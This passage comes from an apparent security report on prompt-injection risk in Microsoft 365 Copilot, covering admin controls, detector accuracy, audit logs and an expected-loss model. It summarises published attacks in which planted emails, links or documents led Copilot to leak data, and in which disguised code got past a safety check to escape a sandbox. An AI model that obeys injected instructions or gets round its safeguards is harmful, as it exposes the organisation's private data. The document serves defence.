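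The guide lists a switch for creating Copilot Pages and Notebooks, but none specifically for creating Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF files, the formats used in the ReLeak file chain. It also lists no switch for outside images in answers. Microsoft often adds settings, so an organization that considers these exits unacceptable should ask Microsoft to confirm in writing whether it now offers switches for them. If it doesn't, the organization can reduce the data Copilot can reach or withhold Copilot from the employees with the most valuable data.

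### Agents, connectors and other tools

Agents and connected tools give an assistant more ways to send data out, but customers can restrict most of them. *Copilot Admin Toggles* lists these settings:

- **Allowed agent types** determines whether employees can install agents from Microsoft, their own organization or outside developers.
- **User access** determines who can use agents at all.
- **Sharing** determines who can share the agents they build with the rest of the organization.
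- **Integrated apps** controls add-ins and plugins, which connect Copilot to other services.
- **Connectors**, in several places, control which outside sources supply data to Copilot or its agents.

Microsoft treats Researcher and Analyst, two assistants for longer tasks, as part of Copilot's core chat, so the agent settings don't apply to them in the same way as they do to agents that employees install.

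A connector that only imports data increases what an attacker could steal and may bring in text that outsiders wrote, but it isn't necessarily a way for data to leave. Tools that send something to another service can leak data directly, for example by posting messages, updating a customer database or creating a support ticket. A tool that only looks things up can also leak data if the other service records the request, such as when an assistant searches an outside business directory for a client's name.

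The guide's minimum standard for financial firms is to keep plugins off unless someone has approved them. This is reasonable for other firms too, provided the reviewer checks where each tool can send data and who can read it there. A tool that writes only to the company's own calendar is much safer than one that posts to a public website, but it can also leak data if the calendar has outside subscribers.

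Some agents also use outside models. According to the guide, the xAI models available in Copilot Studio run outside Microsoft's environment and aren't covered by its data protection terms. They are off by default. Leaving them off avoids sending company data to another supplier under separate terms, but it doesn't stop prompt injection.

### Asking the employee first

If Microsoft can't adequately detect or block a harmful action, it requires the employee's approval. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, for example, but the employee has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft's documentation applies the same principle to other actions that could alter content or send it out. The approval step gives someone a chance to stop a leak, unlike an image that loads automatically.

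Approval works only if the employee can recognize what is wrong. A card number in the middle of a draft is easy to notice, but the same number encoded in the URL of a link labeled "agenda" is not. Checkmarx researchers have demonstrated an attack, Lies-in-the-Loop, that gets around the approval step meant to stop AI agents from running harmful code. People who approve dozens of requests a day are also likely to read each one less carefully.

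Microsoft acknowledges that approvals make its products less convenient, and approvals also conflict with the purpose of features that work unattended. Copilot Cowork, which carries out multistep tasks on its own, is on by default for licensed users, according to *Copilot Admin Toggles*. Administrators can limit it to approved groups and should start with employees whose tasks don't involve sending anything outside the company, since an approval request helps little if the employee has delegated the task to avoid checking each step.

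## Prompt-injection scanners, security gateways and monitoring

Employees can't check everything an assistant reads and writes, so a company may look for software to do it for them. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026), an online directory, listed 17 products in November 2026 that filter a language model's inputs or outputs, 12 of them commercial or cloud services. Such a product can keep an attacker's text from a workplace copilot only if it scans that text first, which is difficult because the copilot reads it inside the vendor's cloud.

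### Where a scanner can sit

| Position | What the product sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway, before delivery | Each incoming email | Shared files, chats, web pages, and what the copilot later retrieves |
| Employee's browser | The question and the finished answer | The retrieved text, and anything the vendor's servers send out |
| Between a company's own application and the model | The whole prompt and the response | Assistants that another company runs |
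| Audit logs | A record of the conversation | Anything the vendor doesn't record |

A mail gateway scans an email before it reaches the mailbox, where Copilot can index it. EchoLeak and all three ReLeak chains began with an email from outside, so a gateway that recognized the email as malicious would have stopped them. But the gateway has to classify each message without information about what the employee will later ask Copilot or which internal files Copilot will retrieve along with the message. It also doesn't scan files that guests upload to SharePoint, and it may not scan mail between colleagues.

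A browser extension can warn an employee who is about to paste a client list into a chat, and it might block an answer that contains a suspiciously long image address. But it can't inspect the email that caused the answer, because Copilot's search and model both run in Microsoft's cloud, and only the question and answer cross the customer's network. It also doesn't protect employees who use Copilot in the desktop version of Word.

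A company that builds its own assistant can scan every retrieved document before adding it to the prompt, because its own code assembles the prompt. Many products are designed for this situation. According to Agent Security Index, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails checks text that an application submits, Cloudflare's product inspects traffic to AI applications at the edge of its network, and Microsoft's Prompt Shields can scan what tools return to agents built on its Foundry platform. A customer can't insert any of them into Copilot, because Microsoft assembles that prompt. A company that builds its own assistant to gain this control also has to take over the work that Microsoft does on permissions, links and images.

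The large vendors offer some interfaces for outside inspection. Since 2025, customers have been able to connect an outside security service to agents they build in Copilot Studio. Before the agent uses a tool, it sends the service the conversation and the details of the planned action, and the service can block it. If the service doesn't reply within about a second, the agent goes ahead. For Copilot's own chat, Microsoft lets customers export prompts and responses after the conversation. Google gives administrators logs of how employees use Gemini, and Salesforce can store its assistant's prompts and responses for customers to examine. None of these interfaces appears to let a customer's scanner remove a retrieved email before the hosted assistant's model reads it, so only the vendor's own classifier can do that.

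### How an injection classifier works

An injection classifier is usually a small language model that its developers have trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. It converts a piece of text into a list of numbers, h, and calculates a score:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that attacks score close to 1 and harmless text close to 0. The software flags any text that scores above a threshold, often 0.5. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

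*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examines 15 detectors that range from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind a copilot. The detectors read between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, so the software has to split a long document and score each part.

Two common alternatives are LLM judges and TaskTracker. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to decide whether a text contains an injection. TaskTracker, a research method, records a model's internal activity before and after it reads the outside text. A simple classifier then looks for signs that the model's task has changed, so the method responds to the text's effect on the model rather than to its wording alone.

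The EchoLeak and ReLeak emails got past Microsoft's own detector, which it calls a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA) classifier. The classifier sits in the best possible place, between the retrieved content and Copilot's model. Reddy and Gujral say it would have flagged an email that openly told Copilot to ignore its instructions. A scanner at the mail gateway has less information than the classifier, so it would help only if it caught emails that the classifier missed.

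### A thousand false alarms for each attack

Even an accurate classifier is hard to use when attacks are rare, because almost all the messages it flags are harmless. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 emails, one of which is malicious, and its classifier catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless messages. It will flag about 1,000 harmless messages, which works out at 1,000 / 0.95, or about 1,050, false alarms for each attack caught.

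At 100,000 emails a day, the company would have 100 false alarms a day and one real attack every ten days. If an analyst needed three minutes to check each alarm, the work would take five hours a day. After weeks of finding nothing, the analyst might well stop looking carefully.

Catching more attacks would hardly improve this ratio, since a classifier that caught every attack would still raise 1,000 false alarms for each one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001 per cent would reduce that to about ten per attack. The ratio also depends on how common attacks are, which nobody seems to have measured for prompt injection by email. If one email in 10,000 were malicious, the original classifier would catch 95 attacks in a million messages and raise about ten false alarms for each one caught.

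The company could also make each false alarm less disruptive. A gateway that quarantines a flagged message may delay a customer's order. If the company instead delivered the message with a sensitivity label that Copilot's DLP rule blocks, the employee could still read it but Copilot could not. A thousand such mistakes in a million emails would do little harm. The gateway and the labelling software would have to work together, and the company would need to test whether the label takes effect before Copilot can retrieve the message.

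### The email-assistant challenge

The test that most resembles an attack on a workplace copilot is a public contest organized by researchers at Microsoft and other institutions. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMail-Inject* that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to take over a simulated email assistant between December 2024 and April 2025. To succeed, a participant's email had to get into the assistant's input, avoid detection and make the assistant send a message that the user had not requested. In the hardest scenario, that message also had to contain a profit forecast from another email. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned after each attempt whether the detector had flagged it.

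Fewer than 1 per cent of the 370,724 attempts in the first phase succeeded completely. The researchers strengthened the defences for the second phase and later ran the detectors on every attack that had made the assistant try to send a message. They separately measured false alarms on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron.

| Detector | Attacks caught, first phase | Attacks caught, second phase | False alarms on Enron emails |
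|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's text classifier | 60–68% | 43–49% | 0% |
| TaskTracker | 76–95% | 90–99.8% | 4–6% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5% |
| Several detectors, flagging if any one does | 99.8% | Not reported | 10% |

The ranges cover different versions of the same detector. The detection and false-alarm figures come from separate runs that may have used different thresholds, so they don't describe a single setting.

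Microsoft's production text classifier was the worst at catching attacks, though Copilot may use a different one. Microsoft staff helped run the contest, so the result is hard to dismiss as a competitor's claim. The LLM judge caught nearly everything, but it costs much more to run and would raise 50,000 false alarms per million harmless emails. The combination would raise 100,000, a rate Abdelnabi and colleagues say is too high for practical use without further adjustment. The text classifier raised no false alarms on a sample of 1,000 Enron emails, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 per million emails. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 would produce no false alarms about 5 per cent of the time.

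### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a detector on a fixed collection of old attacks, but a real attacker can change the wording and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations tested 12 defences against attackers who did this. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

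Four of the 12 defences were detectors. An automated search beat Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's commercial Model Armor more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71 per cent of the time. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 participants produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

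The automated attacker saw each detector's confidence score after every attempt, an advantage that someone emailing a company doesn't have. However, anyone can download the three detectors other than Model Armor and practise on a private copy. An attacker who wants to get past Microsoft's classifier can buy Copilot and send test emails to their own mailbox.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that adding more detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem, while Abdelnabi and colleagues found that combining defences helped more than anything else. These findings can both be true. In the hardest first-phase scenario of the email contest, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60 per cent of the teams that attempted it beat the text classifier, but only 17 per cent beat all the defences together. In the second phase, nobody beat the full combination with that model. The combination stopped most teams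 competing for a prize over a few weeks, but this doesn't show that it would stop an attacker with more time and a better method.

### Tests in 2026 and vendors' claims

Detectors that do well on one kind of text can fail on another. In October 2026, Liu compared detectors with each set to a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. PIGuard caught 95 per cent of attacks in a collection of emails, tables and code, but only 2 per cent in simulated office, travel and banking tasks. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 items from the first collection. At its default threshold, it also flagged the harmless message "Password updated", with a score of 1.00.

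A detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on text resembling what AI agents read, caught 82 per cent of attacks in the office tasks and all of those in simulated customer-service work. At its default threshold, it raised almost no false alarms in either. It caught only 38 per cent in the collection of emails, tables and code. Liu used fixed attacks, so all these detection rates would probably be lower against an attacker who adapts. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is ten times the rate in the email example above.

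Legal contracts are particularly difficult for prompt-injection detectors because they consist largely of instructions. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven detectors on contracts in November and found none usable. Some flagged almost every contract and others almost none. No detector beat a simple search for suspicious phrases on every measure. Horizon Labs' detector was the best at telling altered contracts from the originals, but it seemed to detect edits in general rather than hostile ones specifically.

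In both 2026 studies, the second version of Protect AI's detector raised more false alarms than the first. On the customer-service data, the first version wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless items and the second flagged 67 per cent. On the contracts, the second version's false-alarm rate was more than ten times the first's. A company that relies on a scanner should therefore test each update on its own mail before using it.

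Developers' own figures can look much better. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its detector caught 99.9 per cent of attacks in a Russian test set and 88 per cent in an English one. The developers disclose that at least 27 per cent of the Russian set overlapped with the training data. In a separate robustness test, the detector missed 13 per cent of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of harmless ones.

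Two testing companies have drawn up methods for comparing commercial products. In March, SecureIQLab (2026) published a test plan for AI firewalls, which check text entering and leaving a model. According to SecureIQLab, the test also covers retrieved content and has 24 attack scenarios and eight false-alarm scenarios. AMTSO (2026), a testing-standards body, lists the *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* in its register with a publication date of 20 July. NSS Labs' method assesses products in eight areas, including resistance to injection, prevention of data leaks and the quality of their records.

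These methods are more useful to a buyer than a vendor's accuracy figure, provided the results cover enough harmless messages. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 harmless emails with no false alarms. Eight scenarios are enough only if they contain thousands of harmless messages in total. A company can do this part of the test itself, since it already has plenty of harmless email.

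### What scanners are good for

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that no product or appliance fully mitigates prompt injection, and the test results support this, but a scanner can still make an attack harder. In the first phase of the email contest, teams that eventually succeeded had made an average of 89 attempts against the text classifier and 506 against the LLM judge, though the numbers varied widely between teams. Participants could also retry without penalty, whereas an attacker emailing a real company risks discovery with every attempt.

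Wording an attack to avoid detection can also make it less effective. In the first phase, 19 per cent of the emails that detectors flagged had made the assistant try to send a message, compared with 4 per cent of those they missed.

Scanners are most useful against copied attacks. Once researchers publish an attack, people with much less skill can reuse it against companies whose software has the same weakness. For the second phase of the contest, the organizers blocked emails from the first phase and close paraphrases of them, so participants had to find new attacks. Nasr and colleagues defeated every detector they tried, but they also say that detectors can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

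A flagged email is also evidence of a possible attack. If a scanner caught half of an attacker's emails at random, the chance of ten emails all getting through would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. Real attackers would do better, since they can test emails elsewhere and reuse wording that has worked. The alerts help only if somebody can tell the real ones from the false ones.

### What the audit log records

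An audit log can reduce the number of alarms analysts have to check, because Copilot will never use most of the emails that a scanner wrongly flags. If Copilot used one in 100 of the 1,000 harmless messages in the earlier example, an analyst who checked only the flagged messages it had used would have ten false alarms to review. This works only if the log lists everything that Copilot used.

Microsoft Purview creates a record when an employee uses Copilot. The record includes the employee's name, the time, the app, and the files and messages that Copilot accessed, along with any sensitivity labels. It also shows whether Microsoft detected an injection attempt in an item. The record doesn't include the text of the conversation, which Microsoft stores in a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where investigators can search it.

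After a disclosure such as ReLeak, a company could look for conversations in which Copilot used an email from an unknown sender and then produced an unusual image URL. The file chain would be harder to trace, because a log of what Copilot read and wrote probably wouldn't show the request that Microsoft's servers made.

Copilot's log has been unreliable. In August 2025 Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported that Copilot could summarize a file without the log showing the access if the user asked it not to link to the file. Microsoft fixed the problem that month but told Korman that it did not plan to notify customers. Companies may therefore not know that their older logs are incomplete.

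An attacker would have good reason to exploit such a gap. EchoLeak's email included a line that kept the email out of Copilot's sources, which Reddy and Gujral classify as a failure of security logging and monitoring. If Copilot's log had left out the email for the same reason, an investigator would have seen the conversation but not the message that caused the leak. Korman's finding makes this plausible, although nobody seems to have tested it with EchoLeak before Microsoft fixed either problem.

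Retention can also be too short. Microsoft keeps standard audit records for 180 days, so when Cato published ReLeak on 3 December 2026, a customer's records went back only to early June. The flaws could have existed for much longer. A company that copies its audit records to its own storage can search further back when the next attack becomes public.

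## How much the controls reduce exposure, tested against known attacks

A customer can compare the controls by working out what each one would have done at each step of a published attack. EchoLeak and ReLeak are an easy test for a rule against email from outsiders, since all four of their attack chains began with such an email. Three other attacks that researchers published in 2026 began with a link or a document.

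### SearchLeak, ChatMate and CoSnitch

The data security company Varonis disclosed the SearchLeak attack in June 2026. When an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft page, Copilot carried out a request inside the link as if the employee had typed it. Copilot could search the employee's mail, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive. In Taler's example, Copilot put an email subject line containing a login code into an image address, which Bing passed on to the attacker's server. Because the attacker's instructions arrived as the employee's own question, a copilot that treated all retrieved text as untrusted would still have followed them.

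The ChatMate attack, published in August, began with a document containing hidden instructions. When an employee asked Copilot about the document, the instructions made it run code that broke out of its sandbox. The attacker could then ask Copilot questions, read the full answers and decide what to ask next. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, calls this remote prompt execution. Copilot has a safety check that refuses suspicious code, but Lahav's team at the security company Rubrik got past it by disguising the code as a harmless task. In rare cases, Copilot examined the hidden code first and refused to run it.

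ChatMate made more data vulnerable than EchoLeak did, because the attacker no longer depended on what the employee asked. An attacker could ask about acquisitions, learn a target's name from the answer, and then ask for the price.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes attacks on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. A link made the assistant run an attacker's request as soon as the page opened, collect data from connected services such as Gmail and Google Drive, and send it out by fetching a web address. A web page that the user asked Copilot to summarize could also plant instructions in its memory, where they remained through password changes until the user deleted them. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed them about eight months later.

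The software company Hexnode notes that the published research does not show that CoSnitch affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack still matters to employers because employees may connect work accounts to the consumer product.

### Five attacks against five controls

In the table below, a control "breaks the chain" if it removes one of the three conditions that Willison (2025) applied to EchoLeak: private data, an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The attack then fails in its published form. A control "limits the loss" if the attack still works but reaches less data. Narrower retrieval covers both corrected permissions and blocked SharePoint sites, and scanners include the vendor's own.

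| Attack | Narrower retrieval | Label exclusion | External-email exclusion | Web search off | Scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Limits the loss: fewer files can enter the model's input | Limits the loss: Copilot leaves out labelled text | Breaks the chain: Copilot never retrieves the email | No effect: the data left through an image | No effect: Microsoft's classifier missed the email |
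| ReLeak | Limits the loss: fewer files can enter the model's input | Limits the loss: Copilot leaves out labelled text | Breaks the chain: Copilot never retrieves the email | No effect: the data left through an image, a file or code | No effect: Microsoft's classifiers missed the emails |
| SearchLeak | Limits the loss: the search finds fewer files | Limits the loss: Copilot withholds the text, but perhaps not the titles | Limits the loss: the link still works, but Copilot can't find outsiders' mail | No effect: Bing was fetching an image | No effect: the link led to a genuine Microsoft site |
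| ChatMate | Limits the loss: the attacker's questions find fewer files | Limits the loss: Copilot leaves labelled text out of its answers | Limits the loss: the document still works, but Copilot can't find outsiders' mail | No effect: the attacker's connection ran through escaped code | No effect: Copilot's safety check passed the disguised code |
| CoSnitch | No effect: the data came from connected apps | No effect: the company's rules don't cover the consumer product | No effect: the company's rules don't cover the consumer product | No effect: the company's setting doesn't cover the consumer product | No effect: the link led to a genuine Microsoft site |

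Only the scanner verdicts for EchoLeak, ReLeak and ChatMate come from the actual attacks, and they apply only to Microsoft's own checks. The other 22 verdicts are inferences from how each control works. Nobody seems to have published a test that ran any of these attacks both with and without a customer's controls turned on.

The inference is strongest for external email. When Microsoft 365 for IT Pros turned on Microsoft's rule, Copilot could no longer find an outsider's message, so an attack that depends on such a message couldn't start. This assumes that no colleague has forwarded the email. Ravia's statement that no setting could have prevented EchoLeak predates the rule.

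The same rule would probably have reduced what SearchLeak could steal. Login codes usually come from senders outside the organization, so with the rule on, Copilot shouldn't have found the message in Taler's example. Microsoft says the rule covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, but SearchLeak attacked Copilot's enterprise search page, so customers would need to test whether the rule works there too.

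Labels would have been less useful in that example, because the attacker took the email's title, which a DLP rule may leave visible. The ChatMate verdicts are less certain because they depend on the attacker's questions passing through the same checks as an employee's, and someone who has escaped the sandbox might get around those checks.

Turning off web search has other benefits, but it would not have stopped any of the five attacks. An organization that turned it off because of EchoLeak would have lost a useful feature without blocking the route EchoLeak used to send data out.

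The scanner column may understate how much scanners help. Someone could scan ChatMate's document for hidden text before an employee opened it, and Taler recommends looking for Copilot links that contain instructions. Dor Yardeni of Varonis says in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) that both of the company's Microsoft 365 Copilot attack variants arrived through such links. A mail filter could hold any outside message that contains one. False alarms should be rare, since suppliers have little reason to send customers a ready-made question for the customers' Copilot. The filter wouldn't catch a link sent over WhatsApp.

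To reduce exposure to CoSnitch, a customer has to look beyond its Microsoft 365 settings. Varonis advises organizations to review which apps employees have connected to Copilot and disconnect any that nobody needs. A company could also forbid employees to connect work accounts to consumer assistants.

### A simple model of expected loss

The table shows which controls help but not by how much. For attacks that arrive by email, a rough estimate multiplies five quantities:

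expected loss per year = attempts × chance retrieved × chance obeyed × chance an exit works × value reachable

- **Attempts** is the number of malicious emails that reach employees in a year.
- **Chance retrieved** is the probability that Copilot adds one of them to the model's input.
- **Chance obeyed** is the probability that the model then follows the instructions, including the chance that the email gets past any classifier.
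- **Chance an exit works** is the probability that the data gets out once the model has tried to send it.
- **Value reachable** is the harm that a successful leak would do, in whatever unit the organization prefers.

Suppose a company receives 20 malicious emails a year. Copilot retrieves 30 per cent of them, the model follows the instructions in 20 per cent of those, and data gets out in half of those cases. These invented figures give 20 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 leaks a year, or about one every 20 months. If a leak costs 100 units, the expected loss is 60 units a year.

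Suppose excluding external email cuts the chance of retrieval from 0.3 to 0.03. The chance doesn't fall to zero because colleagues forward messages and some outside text arrives by other routes. Suppose also that label exclusion keeps the copilot from accessing the most sensitive files, which reduces the value of a leak from 100 to 40.

| Controls in place | Leaks per year | Value reachable | Expected loss per year |
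|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 100 | 60 |
| Label exclusion | 0.6 | 40 | 24 |
| External-email exclusion | 0.06 | 100 | 6 |
| Both | 0.06 | 40 | 2.4 |

Because the model multiplies its terms, the percentage of the loss that a control removes doesn't depend on the values of the other terms. Excluding external email removes 90 per cent of the loss whether the company receives 20 malicious emails a year or 2,000. Together the two controls remove 96 per cent. A company can therefore compare controls without knowing how often it will be attacked, provided it can estimate how much each control changes the term it acts on.

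An average also doesn't show how large a single loss would be. With both controls on, the company would expect a leak about once in 17 years, and that leak would still cost 40 units. A large company may treat that as an ordinary business risk, but it might put a small law firm out of business.

### When both controls fail together

The figure of 2.4 assumes that both controls always work. Microsoft's external-email and label rules are both DLP policies for Copilot and depend on Microsoft's software to find the policy and withhold the item, so one fault could disable both. A customer mistake could also disable both, such as limiting the rules to an administrative unit, which Copilot policies don't support.

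Suppose that such a fault disables both rules 10 per cent of the time. The expected loss becomes:

0.9 × 2.4 + 0.1 × 60 = 2.16 + 6 = 8.16

This loss is more than three times the loss with working controls, and nearly three-quarters of it occurs during the tenth of the year when the rules are off. If each control failed 10 per cent of the time but independently of the other, the loss would be 5.24, because one control would usually be working when the other failed.

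Ten per cent of a year is about five weeks, and the CW1226324 incident shows that a failure can last for weeks. Roughly a month passed between the first customer report and a fix for most of those affected. That fault affected only the label rule, and one incident is not enough to estimate how often such faults occur. In the model, faults account for more than half of the expected loss once they last more than about 14 days a year.

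The calculation may still underestimate the loss, because it spreads attacks evenly over the year. An attacker who pays for Copilot can test it regularly and notice when a worldwide fault has switched off a rule. If half of the attempts came during the faulty tenth of the year, the loss would be 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 60, or 31.2. Attacks that aren't carefully timed could also succeed, because the external-email rule leaves malicious messages in the inbox. If the rule fails in October, Copilot may be able to retrieve everything that arrived since January.

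Because of shared failure, the company should correct file permissions before it improves its labelling. If better labelling cut the loss from a leak from 40 units to 20 while the DLP rules were working, the expected loss would fall only from 8.16 to 7.08, since labels do nothing when the rule that reads them is off. If correcting permissions halved the value within reach, whether or not the rules worked, the expected loss would fall to 4.08. Permissions also depend on Microsoft's software, but a fault in Copilot's DLP rules needn't affect them. Moving old confidential mail out of employees' mailboxes would have the same advantage, as would Double Key Encryption for the few files that need it.

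If the company also tested both rules every week with harmless messages and paused Copilot whenever one failed, a five-week fault would leave it exposed for at most about seven days, and the expected loss would fall to about 3.5. This large reduction would take perhaps half an hour's work a week, but it depends on someone having the authority to pause Copilot.

### What the model leaves out

Excluding external email makes an emailed instruction much less likely to work, so an attacker may send links like the one in SearchLeak instead. The estimate for a link uses the chance that an employee clicks it in place of the chance that Copilot retrieves the email. Copilot is probably more likely to follow an instruction in a link, because it treats the text as the employee's own request. With 20 links a year, a 5 per cent chance of a click, an 80 per cent chance that Copilot follows the instruction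 and the same chance as before that the data gets out, the company would suffer 0.4 leaks a year. The expected loss would be 40 instead of 6. Label exclusion would reduce it to 16 if the stolen data were in labelled items.

Microsoft's fixes have the same problem. Antipov notes that ReLeak's image chain sent data through Bing by a route similar to SearchLeak's. Cato reported its findings to Microsoft within about ten weeks of SearchLeak's disclosure, after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak. Attackers can also learn from Copilot's own responses. Varonis's researchers found the setting behind CoSnitch by repeatedly asking Copilot why it could not run a request automatically. Each refusal included a technical explanation, and one included the setting's name.

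As new features add exits, the chance that at least one works rises. If the exits are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…, where each e is the chance that one exit works. Suppose Copilot starts with the single exit in the example, at 0.5, and new features add two more, each at 0.2. The combined chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, which raises the expected loss from 60 to 81.6. If Microsoft then closes the first exit completely, the expected loss is still 43.2, even though that exit was the most likely to work.

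Faisal observes that this has already happened with images, generated files and code. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes further flaws, now fixed, in Microsoft 365 Copilot and the consumer version. One let an attacker send data out through an HTML preview, and another let an attack persist through Copilot's memory. The model doesn't handle memory well, because it counts each malicious email as one chance to steal data. An instruction planted in memory can affect every later conversation, and an attacker with ChatMate's kind of access can keep asking questions after a single success.

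The model also uses the same averages for all employees. Suppose ten of the 20 emails go to executives, whose copilots retrieve half of them and can reach data worth 180 units. The other ten go to staff whose copilots retrieve a tenth and can reach data worth 20. The averages are still 0.3 and 100, but the expected loss is 92 instead of 60, because the emails Copilot is most likely to retrieve can also reach the most valuable data. Executives account for 90 of the 92. Excluding external email for them alone, with the same 90 per cent cut in retrieval, would reduce the total to 11, and everyone else could keep using Copilot with customers' mail.

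The largest gap is the lack of real attacks from which to estimate any of the terms. Nobody has reported a theft using EchoLeak or ReLeak, and Varonis found no evidence of real attacks using CoSnitch. This suggests that the invented rate of 0.6 leaks per customer per year is much too high for an ordinary customer. At that rate, Copilot's first 10,000 business customers would suffer 6,000 leaks a year. Even if victims noticed and disclosed only one in 1,000, there would be about six public cases a year.

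The true rate of theft may not be close to zero. These attacks left few traces that a customer could see, so perhaps fewer than one theft in 1,000 would come to light. Criminals may also have had easier ways to steal data until now. A company can't get a usable figure from either possibility.

Severity scores don't measure a particular company's exposure either. They rank flaws for repair and don't account for how often anyone will attack the company or what its files are worth. Ratings of the same flaw can also differ. According to Taler, Microsoft gave SearchLeak its highest severity rating, critical. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, or medium, because the victim had to click. The US National Vulnerability Database assessed it as needing no action by the user and gave it 7.5. ChatMate and CoSnitch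 both scored 8.8, according to Lahav and TechRadar, though only ChatMate is known to have given an attacker access to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

A company can measure some of the terms itself. An administrator can count how many of last month's outside emails appear in Purview's record of what Copilot used. If Copilot used 200 of 10,000, an ordinary outside email had about a 2 per cent chance of being retrieved that month. An attacker's email would probably be retrieved more often, because the attacker can write it to match common questions, as Aim's researchers did. Weekly tests show how often the rules fail, and file owners can roughly value what each employee's copilot can reach. The company still has to guess the number of attempts and the chance that an unknown exit works, so the model is more reliable for choosing which control to add than for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

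## Bans, pauses and staged rollouts

A model of expected loss can help an organization choose between controls, but the organization must still decide who should have the copilot at all. Organizations have five main options and often combine them.

| Option | What the organization does | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Blocks the copilot for everyone, without stating what would make it acceptable | A fresh decision |
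| Pause | Stops or postpones use until the vendor or the organization meets stated conditions | Evidence that the conditions hold |
| Pilot | Gives the copilot to a limited group for a fixed period to find something out | The results at the end of the period |
| Rollout by role or data type | Gives some teams the copilot first, or lets it use some kinds of data first | The results of each stage |
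| Deployment with features removed | Provides the copilot but turns off certain functions or sources | A review of each missing feature |

A pilot protects only the employees who aren't in it. If a company with 10,000 employees gives Copilot to 100 of them, including the chief executive, its exposure falls by much less than 99 per cent.

A rollout by role has a similar gap. If the lawyers don't have Copilot, an attacker can't use it to search their mailboxes. But the advice they emailed to the sales director is also in the director's mailbox, where the director's Copilot can find it. To protect the advice, the organization also has to restrict which data Copilot can read.

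### The US House of Representatives

The US House of Representatives removed Copilot from its Windows devices and blocked it on 29 March 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Copilot Use Banned in House Amid AI Data Concerns* (2024). Catherine Szpindor, the House's chief administrative officer, told congressional offices that its cybersecurity office saw a risk of "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

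The ban applied to the commercial version, and Szpindor's office said it would evaluate a government version when Microsoft released one. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024) reports that five days later she told staff about the planned review. The decision was therefore closer to a pause than a permanent ban.

House technical staff began testing Microsoft's products in June 2025, and Speaker Mike Johnson announced the return of Copilot on 17 September. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reports that up to 6,000 licences were to be available for one year to a limited number of staff in each office, with "heightened legal and data protections". Early adopters and leadership staff got access first, although leadership offices probably hold some of the most sensitive mail. FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to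 Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) describes the deployment as a pilot that followed more than two years of internal work on AI.

House offices could sign up for Copilot from January 2026. By August they were using about half of the licences, and the House had extended the deal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). An office is supposed to have its own AI policy before it gets Copilot, but most of the staff interviewed didn't know the rules.

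House guidance forbids staff to put sensitive material, such as information about constituents, into a chatbot. That rule makes sense for a chatbot that receives only what staff type, but it is harder to apply to a copilot connected to a congressional mailbox, which can retrieve a constituent's letter without anyone pasting it in.

The House originally objected to where its data went, which Microsoft could address with a different service and new contract terms. Neither change would stop a model from following instructions in an email. The House imposed the ban more than a year before Aim disclosed EchoLeak, and began its tests in the month of the disclosure. It is not publicly known whether officials took the attack into account.

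### The European Parliament

The European Parliament disabled built-in AI features on official devices on 16 February 2026, according to OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026), which calls the measure precautionary, with no reported harm. The features included writing assistants, text and web page summaries, and virtual assistants. Email and calendar apps continued to work.

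Accounts differ on which devices the European Parliament's decision covered. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) mentions tablets and smartphones, while Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* also mentions laptops. The Parliament declined to name the manufacturers or operating systems, so the decision can't count as a ban on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

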